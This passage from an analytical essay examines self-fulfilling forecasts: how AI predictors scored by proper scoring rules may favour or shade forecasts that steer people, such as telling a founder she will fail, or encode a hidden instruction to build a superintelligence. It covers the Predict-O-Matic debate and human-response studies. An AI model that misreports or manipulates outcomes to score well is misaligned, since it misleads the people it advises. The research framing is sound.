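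Palacio-Vera also found that Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion holds only when the group includes a significant share of hermits. It can fail among trackers, where a forecaster whom everyone believes can announce a run and be right, even if nobody could have worked out privately whether one would happen. She mainly needs credibility, which a widely trusted oracle would have.

### How far it can be from the baseline

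A self-consistent forecast can be very different from what would have happened without any forecast. The bank-run function describes what depositors do after each possible announcement. It doesn't cover the case where the newspaper prints nothing, and depositors might do something different then.

Stuart Armstrong, who also described the company owner who gave up after a forecast of no profit, illustrated this with a perverse donor. The donor can give up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks how much you think you will get. Whatever you say, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than your prediction.

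If you predict £1,000,000, you get £999,999, and if you predict £999,999, you get £999,998. The only correct prediction is £0, and if you make it you receive nothing. If the donor had added £1 instead, the only correct prediction would have been the maximum, £2,000,000. These answers would be the same if the adjustment were a penny or the original cheque were for any other amount. The correct prediction depends entirely on how the donor responds to predictions.

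Tolerating small errors does not solve this. If being within £1 counts as correct, every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 is correct, so accuracy can no longer be used to choose among them. The average of these predictions is £1,000,000, the amount on the original cheque, but Armstrong pointed out that this is a coincidence of the numbers he picked.

Real donors, as Armstrong acknowledged, are rarely this sensitive to predictions. In a variation on his example, the donor starts from the £1,000,000 cheque, moves the amount halfway towards your prediction, and then takes off £1. The correct prediction is then £999,998, only £2 below the baseline. If the donor moves nine-tenths of the way, it is £999,990, and at 99% of the way it is £999,900. It falls to zero only if the donor follows your prediction almost completely. So when people give a forecast little weight, a self-consistent forecast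 should usually be close to the baseline.

That reassurance doesn't cover forecasts that give people a new idea about what to do, as the forecast of zero profit did for the company owner. In another of Armstrong's examples, someone asks the oracle which stock on an exchange is the most undervalued. The answer gives all the traders a reason to buy that particular stock, which they didn't have before.

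His most unusual case is an oracle that forecasts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, and converted to letters by their position in the alphabet, the digits spell SUPERINT. The owner reads this as a suggestion and builds a superintelligence, which then earns exactly that amount. The oracle would only have to find a number that would be correct once the owner had read it, and would not need the goal of creating a superintelligence. This is far-fetched, and a predictor without a detailed model of its readers would be very unlikely to find such a number. But it shows why a small average response to past forecasts is weak evidence about the next one, since someone who has ignored a hundred ordinary forecasts may still act on one that suggests something she had never considered.

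### When every forecast is self-consistent

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case, called "Leap", in which the curve and the diagonal are the same line. Bob is about to try to jump across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. If he is 30% confident, for example, his chance is 30%. Suppose he believes whatever probability an oracle gives him. Then f(p) = p for every p, and the oracle can't give a wrong answer.

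Leap works like the donor example without the £1. If Bob's chance of making the leap were always one percentage point lower than his confidence, with a minimum of 0%, the only self-consistent forecast would be 0%. If it were always one point higher, with a maximum of 100%, the only self-consistent forecast would be 100%. A difference too small for Bob to notice would therefore determine whether the only accurate forecast led to his death or to a safe crossing.

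The American philosopher William James had imagined a similar leap in the nineteenth century, in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*. A climber in the Alps can escape his position only by a dangerous jump. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. *Self-Verifying Beliefs* reproduces the passage, in which hope and confidence "nerve my feet to execute" what might otherwise have been impossible. But if the climber is afraid, or has just read "The Ethics of Belief", W. K. Clifford's essay condemning belief on insufficient evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair, and falls. James concluded that the climber would be wise to believe what he needs to be true.

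Confidence helps James's climber, but his legs and the width of the gap presumably matter too. Suppose his chance of success is 20% with no confidence and 80% with complete confidence, rising evenly in between, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Only a belief of 50% matches the chance it produces. If he follows James's advice and makes himself certain, he raises his chance to 80% but is overconfident by 20 points. Most climbers would accept that error for a better chance of surviving. Bob doesn't have to choose between success and accuracy, because if he is certain of success he is also right.

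In Leap, every level of confidence is equally accurate if accuracy means that Bob's confidence matches his chance of success, but the levels differ in expected Brier score. Since the penalty for misreporting is always zero, the expected loss is p(1 − p), where p is Bob's confidence. This is 0.25 if he is 50% confident and zero if he is certain of success or failure. Leap is therefore a simple case of a result that Perdomo proved more generally: a forecast can match the chances perfectly and still have the largest expected error of any available forecast. The Brier score gives Bob no reason to prefer certainty of success to certainty of failure, since both score perfectly.

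Bob may also not deserve credit for making himself easier to predict. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten will come out with a probability of one half, but if she is certain that the child is not there, all ten will come out. Believing that the child is there gives Emily an expected Brier loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, because she can't predict what the ten will do. Denying it gives her a loss of 1 for the first child and 0 for the rest. If only total accuracy matters, she should deny that the child is there, which seems absurd.

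If Emily should believe what she sees, then a belief's useful effects on later events are not evidence that it is true. By the same reasoning, Bob loses the advantage of being certain, and every level of confidence is again as good as any other. His wish to survive can still give him a reason to be confident that he will make it, as it does for James's climber. An oracle whose only goal is accuracy has no such reason, and in Leap it could announce that Bob will fall and be just as accurate as if it had announced that he will make it.

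## Why a predictor might favour the forecast of failure

The founder's two forecasts, "5%" and "60%", are both self-consistent, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one an oracle gives. The Brier score does. After an honest forecast, the expected loss is q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of success once she has heard the forecast and reacted to it. For the founder this comes to

"5%": 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475

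"60%": 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Lower scores are better, so a predictor that chooses the answer with the best expected score will output "5%". Its expected loss is then about a fifth of what it would be for "60%". The founder quits and can expect 0.5 instead of 3. The logarithmic rule leads to the same choice, with expected losses of about 0.20 for "5%" and 0.67 for "60%".

### A preference for certainty

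The expected loss q(1 − q) is small whenever the outcome is nearly certain, whether that outcome is success or failure. If working gave the founder a 99% chance of success, a forecast of "99%" would have an expected loss of 0.0099, and the predictor would choose it. The switch comes at 95%, where success after working is as certain as failure after quitting, and below that the predictor still forecasts "5%". If working gave her a 90% chance, it would forecast "5%" because the expected loss would be 0.0475 instead of 0.09, although working would be worth 6 to her.

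The forecast that leads to quitting usually has the lower expected loss because an abandoned project's outcome is easier to predict than that of a company that stays open, which depends on its customers, its rivals and its bank. The founder's company might still find a buyer after she quits, so a little uncertainty remains. Without that possibility, its chance of success would be zero, and a forecast of "0%" would have an expected loss of zero. A forecast of success could at best match that, and only if success were guaranteed. So a predictor that maximises its expected score will nearly always forecast failure if that forecast would make people abandon the project and abandoning it would guarantee failure.

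For some decisions, however, the forecast with the better score also happens to lead to the better outcome. A patient with an infection might have a 50% chance of recovering without an antibiotic and a 98% chance with one. If hearing "98%" persuades the patient to take the drug, that forecast has a loss of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% that leaves the patient untreated.

A predictor that chooses by expected score would give a forecast of 5% to all 100 founders in the earlier example, so a founder who knew this should ignore the forecast and keep working. But if founders did that, 5% would no longer be accurate for the eighty who could succeed by working, and the predictor would have to give them 60%. Its forecasts would then be informative, and founders would again have a reason to take them into account.

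Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version of the preference for certainty. When a question has two possible outcomes and several self-consistent forecasts, the one with the best expected score is always the highest or the lowest, never one in between. In their bank-run example, the expected Brier loss is 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 for 90%. The middle forecast scores worst and the other two tie, so the score gives no reason to prefer a forecast after which one bank in ten suffers a run over a forecast after which nine in ten do.

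### When the best-scoring forecast is dishonest

The predictor has been honest so far, in the sense that its forecast matched the true chance. That was because the founder either works or quits, and small changes in the forecast don't affect her. Many people respond more gradually. Take a second founder, who puts in more hours the more confident she feels, so that

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4(p − 0.4).

Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises her chance of success by 0.4 of a point. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

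If the oracle says "20%" instead, she works less and her chance falls to 32%. The forecast is now wrong by 12 points. Its expected loss is

0.32 × 0.68 + (0.2 − 0.32)² = 0.2176 + 0.0144 = 0.232,

which is lower than 0.24. The oracle loses 0.0144 by misreporting, but it gains 0.0224 because her company's fate has become easier to predict. No other report does better than "20%".

A line of calculus shows where the best report lies. Unless it is exactly 0% or 100%, it satisfies

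p − f(p) = (slope of f at p) × (p − 0.5).

For the second founder, both sides equal −0.12. The best report is honest only if the right-hand side is zero, which requires f to be flat at that point or the report to be exactly 50%. "5%" is honest for the first founder because her response is flat on either side of the point where she changes her mind. If people respond even slightly to small changes in a forecast, the predictor can usually gain by moving the forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

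The shading can take the forecast all the way to 0%. If the second founder's response were f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the honest forecast would be 33%, with an expected loss of 0.222. The best-scoring forecast would be 0%, with an expected loss of 0.2. The oracle would announce that failure was certain, although one in five such founders would still succeed after hearing it.

Shading also breaks the tie in the bank-run example. A newspaper's AI that could print any number would do best to forecast a run with certainty. Runs would then hit 94.6% of banks, and the expected loss would be 0.054. Its best reassuring forecast would be about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078. Exaggerating an alarming forecast reduces the loss more because raising the forecast from 90% to 100% makes runs 4.6 points more common, whereas lowering it from 10% to 0% makes them only 1.9 points less common.

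### The general results

These examples are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then with probability one no self-consistent forecast is the best-scoring report, setting aside reports of exactly 0% or 100%. The formula above suggests why, since a self-consistent forecast could be best only if the curve were perfectly flat where it crosses the diagonal, or crossed it at exactly 50%, and either would be a coincidence. Their result covers every smooth proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. A designer can't avoid the problem by asking only questions that have a single self-consistent answer, because the second founder's question has only one and the best report still differs from it.

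They also showed that with two outcomes and the Brier score, the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. A slope of 0.4 therefore allows an error of up to 20 percentage points, which is the error in the "0%" report. The limit under the logarithmic rule is about 0.22 times the slope. Under that rule, the best-scoring report for the second founder is about 27%, which makes her chance about 35%, so the forecast is wrong by eight points rather than twelve. The logarithmic rule also gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who calls something impossible that then happens, so a false "0%" never scores best. Developers train language models on the logarithmic rule, so its lower figures are more relevant to those models.

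For questions with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how steep f can be can, in theory, choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to honest as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed such rules using exponential functions, whose penalties grow very quickly as the forecast rises. To hold the error to one percentage point when f has a slope of at most 0.4, a rule of this kind must penalise a small misreport nearly 800 times as heavily at 67% as at 50%. If the slope can be as high as 1, the ratio is about 17 million. A model trained this way might learn to be careful only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that the stakes vary in roughly this way under every rule that achieves the same accuracy, so a different formula wouldn't avoid the problem.

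The remedy also leaves the predictor to choose between self-consistent forecasts. The exponential rule favours the highest available probability of whichever outcome the designer lists first. The oracle would tell the first founder "60%" if the designer listed success first and "5%" if the designer listed failure first. Even if the designer knew which outcome was better and ordered the list accordingly, the oracle would still favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

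The remedy fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, such as a company closing, selling itself to a rival or growing. No proper scoring rule can then guarantee that the best-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to honest. When people react only weakly to the forecast, the possible error grows at least in proportion to the strength of their reaction.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for questions with five outcomes and searched for the best Brier report for each. The search finished within two minutes for 948 of them. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones, was 0.100. An oracle that put one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low would be off by about that much. A quarter of the errors were below 0.042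 and a quarter were above 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast gave some outcomes much higher probabilities than others, which agrees with the two-outcome formula. Real audiences don't respond like random linear functions, so the simulation doesn't show how wrong a forecast for an actual founder would be. But it suggests that noticeable errors can occur without a carefully contrived response.

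### How a predictor could come to choose this way

These results all assume a predictor that compares possible answers by the score each would earn, given how people would react. Ordinary training instead adjusts the model so that its forecast would have been closer to the outcome that occurred, without rewarding it for having changed that outcome. For the second founder, repeated adjustments of this kind lead to the honest answer, 40%.

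*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways in which a predictor might learn to exploit its influence anyway. The most direct is training that rewards the predictor for changing outcomes. Developers might do this deliberately. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's purpose as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data they themselves bring about. A lender whose credit model changes how applicants behave might reasonably want this. If the developer of the founder's oracle had the same aim and measured success only by the Brier score, the oracle would learn to forecast 5%.

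Hudson tested this kind of training in a small simulation. A neural network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Hudson let the training signal run through the decision, so the network could reduce its loss by influencing the decision as well as by predicting more accurately. Its predictions for the chosen action became very accurate, but its predictions across all eight actions improved at first and then got worse, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training.

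The habit strengthened itself. An action the network forecast badly would produce a large loss if chosen, so training pushed the network to discourage that action rather than learn about it. An oracle with few examples of founders who kept working could likewise fail to learn about them, because steering founders towards quitting would let it avoid the cases it predicted worst. Hudson built the steering signal into the training on purpose, so the simulation shows what such training produces, but not how often developers would train a model this way.

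People can also select for the habit without training anything. Two firms might sell oracles that are equally accurate, except that one forecasts 5% for founders like the first and the other forecasts 60%. After a few thousand founders, the average Brier losses would be close to 0.0475 and 0.24, and customers comparing track records would buy the oracle that forecasts 5%. Neither oracle compares possible answers. Hudson mentions economic competition as one such selection pressure. Another is population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and keep copying the most successful.

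A predictor might instead search through possible answers itself. It would draft "5%" and "60%", estimate how the founder would react to each, and give the answer with the better expected score. Developers could build in this search, or a model could learn it during training because searching helps with other problems. A language model that reasons at length before it answers could in principle carry out the search in its written reasoning, where someone might notice it.

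The hardest case to rule out is a model trained only on past events. Its forecasts could not affect events that had already happened, so f was flat for all of them. A model that follows the rule "report the chance of the event" and a model that follows the rule "give the answer with the best expected score" would then agree on every training question, because under a proper scoring rule honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. No test on past data could distinguish the two models, since they would differ only once people began to act on the answers. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn more broadly that if all we know about a model is that its developers trained it to predict, it could do anything in unfamiliar situations. They still think that prediction is simple enough to give developers a better chance than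 most goals would of getting a model that pursues what they intended.

Much of the analysis assumes that the predictor is "myopic", meaning it makes each answer the best prediction it can and doesn't use early answers to make later ones easier to get right. A myopic oracle wouldn't give a founder a bad forecast today to make her more predictable next year. But myopia doesn't protect the first founder, because "5%" already has the better expected score on the single question she asked.

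Developers may also retrain a predictor on outcomes that its earlier forecasts influenced. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can generalise from people who have reacted to it. In the worst case, the people in its data make its predictions come true while the wider public does the opposite. They found a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. If founders quit whenever an oracle gives them a 5% chance of success, it would collect a long record of failures and very little information about what those founders could have achieved.

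### The Predict-O-Matic debate

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about whether an ordinary predictor would behave like this. In the story, a company's staff disagree about what its prediction machine will do. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine must somehow choose among them. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its outputs to resemble past observations more closely. This process is not designed to find a self-fulfilling forecast, and it might cycle through forecasts forever. Demski intended none of the characters to be entirely right.

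The story's economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders earn money by improving on the current price. Paying the machine this way would remove its preference for certainty. If the market price is 60% and a new forecaster persuades the founder that her chance is 5%, she quits, and the new forecast beats the old one by (0.6 − 0.05)² = 0.3025 in expected Brier loss. If the price is 5% and the new forecaster persuades her that her chance is 60%, the gain is the same. The bias towards failure therefore comes from scoring each forecast on its own, and paying for improvement would replace it with an incentive to prove the existing forecast wrong in either direction.

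Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, objected that a predictor needn't account for its own influence. A learning algorithm that receives data about itself looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. Its model of the world might include a machine that makes forecasts, but nothing would identify that machine as the predictor itself. It also can't take its answer into account while it is still working the answer out. Maxwell contrasted this with a famous stock analyst who is about to publish a column calling a share overvalued. The analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, which would make it wrong, and so looks for a column that would stay true after publication. Maxwell argued that a predictor won't perform this extra check unless somebody builds it in.

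Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how such a predictor could still go wrong. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, replied that training favours simple models. He argued that a predictor with enough data about itself would be simpler if it used one copy of the information both to make its forecasts and to describe its own machinery in its picture of the world, instead of storing it twice. Sharing the copy would amount to recognising itself. Maxwell answered that training data seldom describe the model being trained, and that we don't understand our own brains just by having them.

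Lukas Finnveden traced much of the disagreement to how the model is trained. If developers train it on a fixed set of past questions and then stop, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes used to grade it, and Maxwell's picture is plausible. If they instead release its forecasts and train it on what happens next, models whose answers come true after people hear them will do better than models that ignore their influence. Maxwell accepted that this would be different but said it sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind. Finnveden replied that developers could end up doing this while believing they were still doing ordinary prediction.

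This seems to be the right dividing line, and real systems can cross it gradually. A developer who trains an oracle on old questions is on Maxwell's side of it, but one who updates the oracle every month using questions from live customers is moving towards Finnveden's, even if the code hasn't changed.

### A predictor with no preference

An oracle that doesn't account for its own influence still has to give the founder a forecast. An accurate forecast has to be one of the self-consistent ones, and having no preference between them doesn't make the harmless one more likely. Demski made a similar point in reply to Maxwell, saying that a predictor with no procedure for finding self-consistent forecasts might drift to one anyway or might give inconsistent answers forever, depending on the learning method and the situation. He described a person who often asks the predictor what they are going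 to do and tends to follow its answer. The forecasts that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the predictor repeats them, and the person's habits become steadily more regular without either of them aiming for this.

In another reply, Vanessa Kosoy gave a small mathematical model of how such a drift can favour one answer. Each round, a learner predicts either A or B. A happens 99% of the time when the learner predicts it, while B always happens when predicted. The learner assumes that A has a fixed probability, unaffected by its predictions, and tries to estimate it. It chooses each prediction at random, with probabilities matching its current estimate. B happens slightly more often than the learner predicts it, so the estimated probability of A keeps falling until the learner predicts B every time.

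The same reasoning applies to the founder if the oracle announces a bare outcome instead of a probability. If it says "you will fail", she quits and fails 95% of the time. If it says "you will succeed", she works and still fails 40% of the time. When a share x of founders hear "you will fail", the overall failure rate is

0.95x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.55x,

which equals x when x is 8/9. An oracle that only tried to match the failure rate it observed would end up telling about 89% of founders that they will fail. Only 11% of companies would succeed, although 60% would have done so if every founder had worked.

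The oracle in this version drifts towards forecasting failure because forecasts of failure come true more reliably than forecasts of success. It does so without any preference for certainty or any model of people hearing its forecasts. The larger the difference in reliability, the faster the drift. If the oracle gives all past rounds equal weight, its distance from the final share in this version halves each time the number of rounds grows by a factor of just under five. In Kosoy's original example, where the difference is one percentage point, each halving would need 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds, so the drift would never matter in practice unless the oracle gave much more weight to recent data.

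An oracle that announces probabilities instead settles on a forecast such as "5%" or "60%", depending on where it starts, as the newspaper did. The oracle that announces only an outcome is still relevant, because Kosoy argued that a predictor can't list the probability of every possible speech or film and will have to produce a sample. Language models generate text by sampling. A founder who asks one to write next year's news report about her company will get a single story in which the company has either succeeded or failed.

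A month after his first post, Maxwell qualified his position. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), he described how a predictor with no concept of itself might still find a self-consistent forecast. The predictor might believe that some forecaster in the world is always right, whether or not it recognises that forecaster as itself. It would then reject any imagined future in which that forecaster is wrong, and would keep revising the forecast and people's response to it until the two matched. Two predictors that knew about each other but not about themselves could do this together.

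Simple repetition might have the same effect. If the owners keep asking the same question, and each time the predictor knows its last answer and how people responded, its answers can shift step by step until one stays correct after people react to it. When a reader pressed Maxwell for details, he conceded that the story-revising process wouldn't necessarily end in a self-consistent forecast, though he still thought a good search would tend to find one. The lack of self-awareness in his original objection therefore makes deliberate steering less likely, but it doesn't stop forecasts from settling on an answer that harms the person who asked.

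### What tests on language models show

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 on whether language models choose between self-consistent forecasts by expected score, though one would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could describe a founder and exactly how she would react to each forecast, check that the model could identify both "5%" and "60%" as correct, and see which it gave. They could then raise the higher figure, her chance of success if she works, from 60% to 99%. A model that chose by expected score should switch to forecasting success at about 95%, while one that was simply biased towards pessimism should keep forecasting failure.

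The closest evidence on models' knowledge of themselves is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). It measured how language models behaved in nine kinds of test, such as whether a model gives in when a user pushes back, and asked the models to predict their own behaviour. The predictions were almost unrelated to what the models did, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but they did just as well, at 0.28, when asked about "capable AI agents in general". Larger and more advanced models showed no clear gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

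This supports Maxwell's view to some extent, since the models don't seem to have special access to what they will do. But the founder's oracle has little need for such access. To work out that "5%" would be accurate, it has to predict how a discouraged founder will react to a forecast from a trusted AI, and a general understanding of founders and AI systems might be enough for that. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could teach it some narrow self-predictions, but the training changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict.

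### A forecast that contains an instruction

Armstrong's coded profit figure prompts a company's owner to build a superintelligence, which is a far larger effect than discouragement. For an oracle to give this figure because it scores well, the owner has to decode it, treat it as advice and manage to build a superintelligence in time, and the superintelligence has to deliver the profit to the penny. The oracle also has to foresee all of this and consider an enormous range of figures that no ordinary business forecast would include.

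Armstrong acknowledged that many designs couldn't do it. For example, a predictor that had only ever produced routine stock market forecasts would be unlikely to hit on such a figure suddenly. He was more worried about a gradual path. People change their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts, so an oracle that learns from the results would come to favour the ones that best confirm themselves. Over time it might become skilled at influencing its readers, and the stranger answers would then just extend what it was already doing. This would only happen if the oracle trained on outcomes its own forecasts had influenced, so an oracle trained once on old data wouldn't follow this path.

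The coded figure would also have to score better than simpler answers. Armstrong expected it to become "quite standard" for an oracle that learned in this way to forecast zero profit and for the shareholders then to close the company. If the company then earns nothing, a forecast of £0 gets a perfect score without any hidden message, and it is far easier to find than the coded figure. The coded figure could therefore score better only if the owner would keep the company open after hearing a forecast of zero.

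## What happens when people are shown forecasts about themselves

The example assumes that the founder quits at a forecast of 5% and works at 60%. Real people might ignore an AI's forecast or work harder to prove it wrong, which would remove much of the danger. Nobody seems to have measured how founders' behaviour changes with the forecast an oracle gives them. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on people who knew that an AI had predicted their choice, and from studies of students, pupils and voters whose behaviour somebody had forecast.

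### Choosing when an AI has already predicted the choice

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested 1,305 people on versions of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about prediction that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant can take both Box A and Box B or only Box B, and an AI has already predicted which she will do. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. She learns the prediction only after choosing, and she knows that her choice can't change what is in the box.

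Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B. It pays $4 instead of $3 if Box B is full, and $1 instead of nothing if Box B is empty. Someone may still take only Box B because she thinks that if she does, the AI will have predicted it and filled the box. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning because she treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted.

In the comparison groups, a random device determined what went into Box B. Study 3 replaced the boxes with imagined situations and added a human expert as a predictor. The table shows how many people gave up the sure gain.

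| Study | No prediction | AI prediction | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26% | 41% | – |
| Study 2, straight to the choice | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| Study 2, after a chat or trial draws | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Study 3 (303 people, imagined situations) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado found that about 43% of participants gave up the dollar with an AI predictor, compared with about 18% with a random device. The AI predictor multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The AI groups earned between 10.7% and 42.9% less than they would have if everyone had taken both boxes. The range is wide because the lost dollar is a quarter of the $4 available when Box B is full, but all of the $1 available when it is empty.

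Some of these people were probably confused. In Study 1, 26% of participants who faced a random wheel gave up a free dollar, even though nothing had predicted their choice. One participant in an AI group expected the AI to see them as cautious, so they "tried to do the opposite" by taking only Box B. If the AI had predicted that they would take both boxes, though, Box B was empty and taking it alone would earn them nothing. But confusion probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the boxes and payments were the same with the random device.

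Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. In Study 2 they guessed, on average, that it would be right about 62% of the time. A person who reasons evidentially and thinks the AI is right with probability p expects 3p from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − p) from both boxes, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if p is above two-thirds. The average guess was below that, and people who took one box thought the AI was about as accurate as people who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how strongly they felt their eventual choice had to match the one they expected to make.

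In one hypothetical scenario in Study 3, a job-seeker has finished interviewing with one company and can still interview with another. The first company's AI has already predicted whether she will look elsewhere, and the company makes an offer only if the AI predicted that she won't. The company's decision is final, so she loses nothing by going to the second interview, but some participants said they would decline it. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. An oracle may therefore affect people in much the same way as a respected consultant, though Study 3 measured only what people said they would do.

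Study 4 came closest to a self-fulfilling forecast. Its 201 participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. The AI predicted one box every time for about half of them and both boxes every time for the rest. The overall accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The rise came from the people whom the AI always expected to take both boxes. Box B was empty for them in every round, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to take both next time. People would presumably have learned the same thing from an ordinary box that was always empty, but Study 4 had no such comparison. The forecast helped make itself true through the payments attached to it, as a bank's prediction of default can. Belief seems to have played little part, since participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at around 58% throughout. In the final round, 30.6% of this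 group still took only one box, twice the share with a random device in Study 2.

These experiments measured how people choose when told that an AI has predicted their choice, so they provide little evidence about how hard people try after hearing a forecast of failure. Participants never saw the forecast before they chose, and the AI's "predictions" were fixed in advance. Those who gave up the dollar because they saw their choice as evidence of the AI's prediction were trying to match a forecast they hoped it had made, whereas a founder who quits after hearing that her company has a 5% chance of success is giving in to a forecast she didn't want.

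### When people forecast their own behaviour

In another kind of experiment, people make the forecast themselves. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 48% predicted that they would. When the request came, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. The predictions were too optimistic, but making them brought people's behaviour closer to what they had predicted.

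Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, collected eleven tests of this effect and found a modest average correlation of 0.13 between making a prediction and acting on it. In the two largest samples, asking for a prediction made no difference to turnout among 1,139 voters in Seattle or to donations among 390 college alumni. Spangenberg and Greenwald argued that nearly all the voters would have voted anyway, and that the alumni may have resented what looked like a fundraising trick. Both explanations are plausible, but the effect was strong in samples of about 50 and absent in the two largest, so it may be smaller than the average of 0.13.

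The method worked best on people whose past gave them no firm basis for a prediction, such as those who voted only in some elections. This fits the founder's case, since the 5% forecast can mislead her only while she is unsure what her work can achieve. But the people in these experiments mostly predicted that they would do something admirable and then tried to live up to it, while an oracle's forecast of failure gives the hearer nothing to live up to.

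### Telling students that they may fail

Universities send students forecasts of failure, and a few researchers have studied how the students respond. *An AI-based intervention for improving undergraduate STEM learning* describes the experiment closest in design to the founder's case, which took place in a computing course at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln in 2019. Hasan and Khan told 65 first-year students that an AI would send them three forecasts of their final grade. They randomly chose 32 to receive genuine forecasts from a model trained on the records of 537 earlier students. The messages ranged from "You are Good" to "You are At-Risk", which meant a predicted grade below 70%. The other 33 were told that the AI could not make a prediction.

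Three students in the forecast group failed the course (9%), compared with nine in the comparison group (27%). The forecasts therefore appear to have prevented failures, the opposite of what happened to the founder.

However, the result depends on a difference of six students. Hasan and Khan tested only whether the forecasts reduced failure, and got a p-value of 0.035. A test that also allowed for harm would probably have just missed the usual 5% threshold. Some students in the comparison group may also have been unsettled that an AI couldn't predict their grade. The comparison covers everyone in each group, including students who heard from the AI that they were doing well, so it doesn't isolate the reaction to bad news. Of 24 students surveyed from the forecast group, 14 said they had used the forecasting app. Six of those 14 said they put in more effort after seeing the predictions, and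 another six said they sometimes did.

Klenke, Massing and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance*, ran a larger study at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. They estimated each student's chance of passing a statistics exam and, eight weeks before the first exam date, emailed a warning to those below about 40%. Warned students were weaker to begin with, so the researchers compared students just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should have been similar. The warning seemed to raise exam results a little, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

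Klenke and colleagues could easily have missed discouragement because they analysed only the 337 students who sat an exam. Anyone who read the warning and gave up on the course would not appear in the results. About 30% of the warned students sat an exam, compared with 79% of the others. Most of that gap probably has nothing to do with the email, because over half of the warned students had earned no points in the online tests, but the warning could still have led many students to give up. Klenke and colleagues also mention an earlier warning system whose recipients dropped out more often. The researchers who ran it saw some advantages in this, since the students could concentrate on other courses and wasted less effort on one they would fail.

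A later German experiment, reported in *Keeping an Eye on Students* (Berens, Henao and colleagues, 2026), measured how warning emails affected dropout and other outcomes among students with a high predicted risk of dropping out. On average the emails had no significant effect, but the probability of dropping out rose slightly in more structured degree programmes. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got modestly better grades, which looks like a sensible response. Inactive students didn't respond.

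An earlier project report, *FragSte 2.0*, apparently covers the same experiment. It also describes no meaningful change overall, but its subgroup results differ. Active students in computing, mathematics and the natural sciences registered for more exams after a warning and earned more credits. When subgroup results change this much between analyses, the average effect, which is close to zero here, is the safer guide.

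Information can also make students leave without any forecast of failure. In *Information Framing and Student Decisions*, Behlen, Brade and colleagues (2026) studied 2,222 German first-year students. They gave some of them figures on graduate salaries, and gave others the same figures but added that each delay in graduating would cost them such a salary. The second message raised first-semester dropout by 2.8 percentage points, though this could be chance (p = 0.08). Among students already at high risk of dropping out, the increase was 5.9 points (p = 0.025). These students learned that their time was worth more than they had thought, and a good job offer would affect the founder in the same way.

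An average effect near zero may hide benefits and harms that cancel out. EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018) quotes a speaker whose company studied such systems. The speaker said that warnings had worked at some colleges and had an "almost double-digit negative impact" at others, though this was a remark rather than a study. The speaker advised testing the wording on students first and writing to them about their successes as well.

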